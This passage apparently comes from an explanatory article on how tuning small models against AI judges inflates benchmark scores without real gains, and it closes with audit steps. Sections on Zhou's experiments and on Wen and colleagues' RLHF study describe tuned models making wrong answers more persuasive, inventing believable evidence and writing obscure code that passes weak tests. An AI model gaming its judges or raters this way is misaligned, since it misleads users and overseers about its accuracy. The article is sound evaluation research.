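DPO might have made the answers more persuasive whatever the preferences were. To test this, Zhou ran a control that used the same data and method but preferred answers that matched the key over answers that did not. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. Tuning on the judge's verdicts instead raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so the inflation came from the verdicts.

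Zhou also had other models judge the answers from before and after tuning. The last column shows an estimate of how much each judge's pass rate rose, calculated from that judge's error rates and the model's accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Rise in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 19 points |
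| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points |

Gemma and Llama are held-out judges. The true gain was zero, but a check with Gemma would have confirmed more than half of the measured gain, and a check with Llama would have confirmed a quarter. A held-out judge can therefore show that a gain is partly inflated and still leave much of the inflation undetected.

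Even when Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, the panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before tuning and 55 percent afterwards. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the training signal, that share rose from 41 to 73 percent. After that training, Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

### High accuracy leaves little to inflate

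Zhou's headline result comes from an artificial setting. Zhou made the model answer in a rigid data format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept accuracy near 20 percent. This restriction was deliberate, to create room for errors while keeping the task the same. The same model solved 93 percent of these problems when Zhou had it work them out as a judge.

With reasoning switched on, the gap after tuning was much smaller. In a single run on variations of GSM8K problems, where the model started at 84 percent accuracy, the gap was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89 percent, the gap was −4 points because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. The 74-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how ordinary tuning affects a model that can already do the task.

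Small models often have low accuracy even without artificial restrictions. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30 percent of a set of recent programming problems, and its own verdicts overestimated that share by 28 points before any tuning. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the judge approved. The gap between judged and actual accuracy grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with sixteen, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent. Choosing among answers to the same prompt is hard even for a strong judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but using them to choose the best of four answers achieved only 21 percent of the possible gain.

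Chance also affects whether inflation occurs. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, again with no improvement in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A researcher who trained the model only once could have concluded that the method was safe.

Zhou's setup probably inflates scores more than Zephyr's. Qwen3-4B learned from verdicts on its own answers, so training could reinforce the particular mistakes that its judge missed, whereas Zephyr learned from GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers.

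### Making the judge answer first

The judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, yet it accepted 91 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou's explanation is that seeing an answer anchors the judge, so it checks whether the answer looks plausible instead of solving the problem. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2 percent. The judge could see the model's answer while writing its own, but passed it only if the two matched. The share was about the same when Zhou hid the model's answer until the judge had finished writing.

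If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the model. Its false-positive rate then can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent here. A judge that accepts 72 percent of wrong answers is far above that limit, so the model's answers must be influencing it.

Answer-first verdicts also prevented inflation when Zhou used them for training. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the more reliable judge did not make the model better at mathematics.

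This remedy requires an answer that can be matched, so it doesn't work for most chat prompts. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own solution first, but it then rates two answers overall, so an answer that contradicts the judge's solution can still win. The judge must also be able to do the task. On the programming problems, answering first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

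Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions in twelve batches of eight, and a simple search kept the two best-scoring functions from each batch as examples for the next. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests then measured whether the functions worked.

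One task was to write a function that merges number ranges that touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning function also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to answer first, no candidate in either run scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

In another task, reading durations such as "2h 30m" from text, having the judge answer first raised the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so functions with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final functions got the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

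Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve each task a few times beforehand and checking its solutions, which cost about 15 pence. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted that it would have trouble judging that task. But it also solved the range task only once in three attempts, so the perfect result there may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time, and even when it didn't answer first, only 4 of 96 candidates fooled it. Only two of the four tasks left room for inflation, so these results are better evidence that the remedy can fail than of how often it fails.

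Developers who use off-the-shelf judges probably lack this protection. Gozel examined 24 default configurations in popular evaluation software, and none required the judge to commit to an answer and then match it. Nine included an instruction to reason step by step with the answer in view, much like the one that barely helped in Zhou's experiment.

### Knowledge, instructions and safety

Mathematics and programming are only a small part of what people ask chat models. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 test items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They applied DPO with UltraFeedback to three versions of Llama-3-8B that had different supervised tuning, then compared the models' SOS-Bench results with their Arena-Hard scores.

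| Data for supervised tuning | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

After DPO, the judge's score rose in all three cases and more than doubled in two, while world knowledge fell each time. The knowledge losses are small but larger than the margin of error, which is about half a point on each score. Instruction following has a margin of about 3.5 points, so none of its changes is distinguishable from chance. Apart from the judge's score, the only clear improvement was the Magpie model's 5-point gain in safety, which the judge's score may or may not reflect.

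Feuer and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. Their comparison of public leaderboards only weakly supports that conclusion. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Both correlations are positive, and with only eight models, the 0.51 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated with the same two collections at only 0.65 and 0.68. Part of the disagreement would therefore remain even if an AI judge copied human voters perfectly, because what people prefer differs from what such tests measure.

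To find out what drove the verdicts, the team had each judge rate answers overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across models was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because the same judge gave all the ratings and its overall preference for an answer may have raised that answer's style rating.

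A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers directly altered all the answers the Magpie model gave after DPO in the same way.

| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge deducted far less for a wrong fact than for an unpleasant tone. The comparison has limits, since one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, and extreme compression may remove explanations that readers need. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge to save money, and a stronger judge might have caught more errors. No people rated the altered answers, though many would presumably dislike the sarcastic ones too. Still, a judge that deducts only 13 percent when every answer contains an important error measures accuracy poorly.

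### A fresh copy of a public test

An auditor can also keep the marking method and replace the questions. This matters for tests such as GSM8K, whose questions are public and may have ended up in a model's training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new counterpart, GSM1k, for the company Scale AI.

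Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. They were not allowed to use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. It also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The team kept the remaining 1,205 of 2,108 problems private.

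A drop on the new test is evidence of inflation only if the new test is no harder. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt contained worked examples from GSM8K, and the alternative prompt contained examples from elsewhere and used a different answer format.

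| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

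Most versions of Phi and Mistral, and several other small models, did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The drop measured for any single model is less reliable than the overall pattern. For a model that solves about 70 percent of the problems, the drop has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Changing the prompt also reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop from a clear 6.2 points to a doubtful 2.3.

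Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Math-Shepherd still got three-quarters of the new ones right, so most of its score reflected real ability. Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the model version with the best GSM8K score.

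GSM1k has the same weakness as the parallel form of the test in the 1991 school district, because it copies the original's format. A model that had learned only to handle GSM8K's kind of word problem would do well on both. GSM1k also shows that scores on a test with fixed answers can be inflated. Such inflation matters less when researchers compare a model before and after preference tuning, because any memorized answers help both versions, unless the tuning data contains more of the test's answers.

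### When checkable scores rose too

Some preference tuning has clearly improved models on questions with known answers. One of the best examples is Tülu 3, the open model that learned from GPT-4o's ratings. Geng and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter version before and after DPO.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 |
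| IFEval (instruction following) | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 32.8 |

A judge's bias toward long or flattering answers can't explain an 11-point gain on MATH, because a program marks the final answers. OLMo-2-7B, whose developers had built their preference data in nearly the same way, also improved with DPO, from 73.5 to 83.1 on GSM8K and from 25.3 to 30.3 on MATH. These gains make it plausible that greater ability explains part of Tülu's 20.6-point rise on AlpacaEval, but they don't establish how much, since the tests measure different things in different units.

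Meng and colleagues' Llama models, by contrast, did much worse on GSM8K after DPO. Both groups tuned 8-billion-parameter versions, so model size and family do not explain the difference. The training prompts, answers and settings all differed, and the learning rate alone can make such a loss small or large.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains extend to other small models. They applied DPO to seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a public dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They chose the training settings by scores on separate checkable questions, not chat benchmarks. The table shows changes in percentage points. Its last column is for a second dataset with the same prompts, in which Qwen3-4B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every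 rejected one.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MBPP (coding) | Average, judge-ranked answers | Average, two-model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +7.8 | +6.3 | – | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +9.2 | +3.6 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +12.1 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +13.7 | +1.7 | −3.5 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +5.6 | +0.2 | −2.0 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
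| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya-23-8B | +8.8 | +4.3 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

Preference tuning with the judge's rankings raised the average score of all seven models. The averages cover four tests for OLMo2 and seven for the others. Much of the improvement comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Without IFEval, the average gain for the six models with seven tests shrinks to between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Some models also improved at mathematics, but coding scores on MBPP fell for three of those six.

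The last column qualifies Geng and colleagues' finding that a developer can do without an AI judge by always preferring the larger of two models. Curci and colleagues explain the poor results with a short calculation. Suppose the larger model has some habit, such as using bold text, in a share p_c of its answers, and the smaller model in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at that habit could guess which answer was the preferred one with accuracy

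$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, bold text alone identifies the preferred answer 75 percent of the time. More data would not help, since every pair comes from the same two models. DPO can then lower its loss by learning the larger model's habits instead of what makes its answers better.

The preference data fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55 percent of the judge-ranked pairs. Models trained on two-model data also learned to tell preferred from rejected answers much more reliably, but their test results didn't improve to match. Length can't be the only cause, because pairs of OLMo models with almost no difference in length also produced small gains or losses. Drawing the answers from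 nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of the four models tested, but the gain stayed well below that from judge-ranked data.

An AI judge can therefore make preference data either less or more prone to inflation. When the judge ranks answers from many models, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, style predicts the preference label less well.

Two-model data may still work for some purposes. Geng and colleagues got their good results with other pairs of models and a different set of prompts. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that pairs of answers from weak models also improved models trained to reason step by step. Using a stronger model for the preferred answers made little difference to their performance in mathematics but steadily raised their scores in science and coding, which the training had not targeted.

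## Audits against human judgement

Most requests to a chat model have no answer key, so an auditor has to ask people whether the answers got better. Defenders of AI-judged benchmarks can cite Dubois and colleagues, who compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 for win rates corrected for answer length.

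This is good evidence that AlpacaEval can distinguish strong chat models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that a rise in a small model's win rate after tuning reflects a real improvement.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves room for

Corrected win rates on the March 2024 leaderboard ran from about 2 to 50 percent. Models that differ this much are easy to put in order, and a few mistakes hardly affect the correlation. The formula for rank correlation is

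$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the judge puts 37 of 38 models in exactly the voters' order but ranks the last one 13 places too high. That model adds 13² = 169 to the sum, and the 13 models it overtook add 1 each. The total is 182, and the correlation is still 0.98.

A smaller invented example applies this to tuning. Ten models, including a tuned version of model C, each have a win rate from human voters and another from an AI judge.

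| Model | Win rate, human voters | Win rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12 |
| C after tuning | 13 | 22 |
| D | 18 | 18 |
| E | 24 | 24 |
| F, G, H, I | 30, 36, 42, 48 | 30, 36, 42, 48 |

The judge's and voters' rankings differ only in whether they place the tuned model above D, so the correlation is 0.99. But tuning raises the model's score by 10 points with the judge and 1 point with the voters. If the judge had given the tuned model 17 points instead of 22, the correlation would have been exactly 1, even though four-fifths of the gain would still have been inflation.

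The correlation therefore validates levels, or how good the models are relative to one another. To validate a gain, human judges have to compare a model with its own earlier version, just as the school researchers compared gains on two tests rather than checking whether high-scoring pupils did well on both. The Gemma-2-9B model tuned with SimPO is one of the few small models with before-and-after results from both AlpacaEval and human voters, and its scores rose on both.

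A developer also usually compares versions of one model, which differ much less than the models on a leaderboard. Suppose true win rates on the leaderboard have a standard deviation of 12 points and the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The Pearson correlation between true and judged win rates is then 0.98. Among versions of one small model whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same error lowers the correlation to 0.64. Even that is optimistic because it assumes the error is random, and tuning on a similar judge's preferences could inflate the judged win rate of every tuned version.

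AlpacaEval is the best real example of a benchmark that could be inflated despite agreeing closely with people. Its raw win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with human voters, yet asking a model for more detail could raise the model's score. Its designers originally left answer length uncorrected because people showed similar biases in the data they had analyzed. Dubois and colleagues report that AI systems could later exploit the judge's biases far more than they probably could have exploited people's. Correcting for length raised the correlation to 0.98, but the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

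Changing the judge can also change the gaps between models' scores without changing their ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them the same way. But Mistral Large's lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 7.7 with Claude and 11.2 with Mistral Large itself.

Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. So even if people and the automated judge agreed on how much a model had improved, both could be wrong about whether its answers had become more accurate.

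### Imitation models that impressed raters

In 2023, many groups were training small open models to copy ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models to test these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They started from GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and tuned them on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

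About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The quality surprised the researchers. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitation models did worse than their base models.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
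|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the fall may come from the marking, which required an exact match and so gave no credit for correct answers worded differently. Gudibande and colleagues mention a tension between conversational training data and such tests. Still, the broadly trained models did not improve on any of the tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

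The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81 percent, almost as often as ChatGPT itself did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. One imitation model's answer to a technical question about machine learning had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

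The ratings partly reflected a real improvement that users would notice. The imitation models stayed on task, while the original models often ignored instructions. But it would be wrong to conclude from the ratings that the imitation models knew nearly as much as ChatGPT. The last row of the table also shows that imitation can add real ability when the training data focuses on one kind of task.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. This agreement could mean that the AI judge is reliable, or that it and the crowd workers miss the same errors.

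These models were trained by supervised tuning on another model's answers, and their base models are long out of date. The study is a warning about raters, but its scores do not indicate how much today's small models know.

### Tuning that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning itself can make people worse at judging a model's answers. They used reinforcement learning to tune two 7-billion-parameter models, one on reading questions and the other on programming problems. Both tasks had known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

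In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments, and another from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

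Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python assessed answers to 250 questions for each task. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the tuned or the untuned model.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
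|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated human verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The two right-hand columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the tuned model's wrong answers were more persuasive on the same questions. In the reading task, the tuned model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Raters spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so less effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

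The study became a standard example of ordinary tuning teaching a model to mislead, but a later check of its code cast doubt on whether the tuning was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model could seldom find the right answer and received no extra reward for finding it, so the main thing it could learn was to sound convincing.

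Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, a newer model and complete passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing as the reward rose. In their rerun of the original set-up, it had fallen. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but probably not all of the original result, although they attribute the result entirely to it in their summary. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

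Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model. The same kind of cut affected about a third of the problems in the programming task, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

The critique removes most of the support for the claim that normal tuning misleads people by default, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements of human judgement. People approved more wrong answers while the number of correct answers hardly changed, so an auditor who relied on their approval would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points. The flawed set-up also resembles a realistic situation where an AI judge supplies preferences on questions whose answers it can't check.

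### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Publishing only the best of several versions can inflate a score from human voters too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, using records of 2 million votes and 243 models. They identified unreleased models by asking each one who had made it. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google over three months, and none from university groups.

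Singh and colleagues simulated the effect on scores. In their summary of findings, they report that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, which on Arena's scale would turn an even contest into a 64 percent win rate. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, because the best of ten random draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is about 1.9 above it. The first figure therefore implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

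The leaderboard's operators objected to exactly this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they called the spread an arbitrary choice that determined the result. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two reasons why one version scores higher than another. It may really be better liked, or it may have been lucky in a limited number of votes. The part due to luck is roughly

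$$\text{bias} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}}$$

where M is the number of versions, n is the number of votes for each and C is a constant. The operators' own simulation gave a bias of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. By the formula, ten versions would give about 8 points, and four times as many votes would halve the bias.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points each, overlapped, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained places by luck. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap harder to attribute to luck alone.

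The operators have the stronger argument about luck, and the 100-point figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. They also argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers choose their best version. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable when a developer claims only that users will like the model. If the developer claims that the model is more capable, choosing the most popular of 27 versions can inflate its score, and new votes will not correct this because voters will still like the same features.

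The argument also assumes that users get the version that scored well. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an experimental version that Meta had customized for human preference. The operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the openly released version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and had GPT-4o compare its Arena-Hard answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

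| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Chatbot Arena conversations more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same source, while its knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so this does not show that human votes would have changed as much. It does suggest that a model's score on an AI-judged benchmark can rise because training improved it mainly on prompts like the benchmark's, without making it better in general.

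Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private result and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena, now called Arena, adopted neither recommendation. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, any developer may test several private versions if there is capacity, and Arena shares the results only with that developer.

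Arena has tightened other rules. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, which should remove most of the luck from the score. Developers who offer a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. Arena also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost disappeared from voting, many without notice. Readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

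*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A company that sells evaluations to developers it also ranks would have a conflict of interest, though the revenue does not show that anyone bought a better ranking.

### What users and experts can check

Blind votes by users are the most direct evidence that users will like a tuned model's answers, but the voters need to resemble the people the model is meant for. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A small model built for schools or hospitals could do well on Arena and still disappoint its intended users.

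Votes are poor evidence that answers are correct when voters can't check them. The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study shows how much time matters. Its answer key came from three to five readers with no time limit, while the raters had three minutes per question. The raters misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the untuned models' answers, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. After the models were tuned on the imitated verdicts, the raters misjudged 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

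Experts with enough time can check the facts in open-ended answers, which neither ordinary voters nor answer keys can do. For example, a tax lawyer can find the false statement in a well-organized answer about inheritance that no program could mark. Gudibande and colleagues recommended using such experts together with harder prompts. Users' votes are still needed, because a lawyer may be happy with an answer that a client can't follow.

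Hiding the models' names stops a rater's opinion of a company from affecting the verdict, but it doesn't hide the models' style. On an open platform, it may not hide their identity either, because a voter can ask a model who made it, as Singh and colleagues did.

Expert ratings can also be biased when the experts wrote some of the training data. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn about companies that sell training data to developers and then have their own experts rate the resulting models. The experts may favour answers that resemble the ones they wrote, even if they are honest and the test prompts are secret.

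Bansal and Maini illustrated the problem using AI models in place of the experts. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had both teachers judge the two copies on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4o preferred its own student 50.7 percent of the time, but Claude preferred GPT-4o's student only 39.1 percent of the time. Converted to Arena-style ratings, GPT-4o's student was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. This is preference leakage between AI models, so it can't show how strongly human experts would favour their own students. However, an auditor can easily guard against the problem by choosing experts who had no part in writing or rating the training data.

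## How to design a comparison that can detect inflation

A held-out judge may share the usual judge's biases, tests with answer keys cover only part of what people ask a chat model, and voters overlook errors they don't have time to check for. A developer who wants to know how much of a gain is real therefore needs to use several of these checks together, and should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them.

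For *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, but a statistical test is one of the easier things to spot. The review doesn't cover papers that use an existing benchmark to promote a tuned model.

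Without a statistical test, readers can mistake noise for progress. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the claim, such as "tuning made this model more accurate on everyday questions in English", and the smallest amount of inflation that would matter. A developer who does this afterwards can fit the claim to the results.
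2. Keep a copy of the model from before preference tuning and score both versions under identical settings. Whatever the two versions share, such as memorized test answers, then largely cancels out.
3. Use the familiar benchmark and an audit set of new prompts that fits the same claim. Greater ability should show on both, but preparation for the familiar prompts should help only there.
4. Have at least two held-out judges from different companies score both sets, alongside the usual judge. A gain that comes from one judge's taste should shrink.
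5. Repeat the comparison on answers of similar length. The result shows how much of the gain depends on length, which the developer can compare with what users value.
6. Include items with checkable answers, because a program that marks the final answer ignores style.
7. Have people compare a random sample of answers without knowing which version wrote them. Language models may share biases that people lack.
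8. Tune a control copy of the starting model on an unrelated judge's preferences. If the control gains just as much on the familiar benchmark, the usual judge's peculiar tastes probably did not cause the gain.
9. Report every version trained and every judge and setting tried, because the best of many results is partly luck.

The developer should change the prompts and the judge separately as well as together, because changing both at once can reveal inflation but not its source. If a gain disappears on new prompts under the usual judge, the tuning probably fitted the old prompts. If it disappears on the old prompts under a held-out judge, the tuning probably fitted the usual judge. The developer can also mix the new prompts in with the old ones, as self-monitoring school tests do, so that both sets run under the same conditions.

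The control copy needs the same prompts and answer pairs, so that only the labels differ. Its judge should also be about as capable as the usual one. Bansal and Maini chose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers because human voters rated them almost equally. If one teacher had been weaker, a difference between the copies could have reflected worse training data. But two capable judges agree on most pairs, so the control copy also learns any bias they share.

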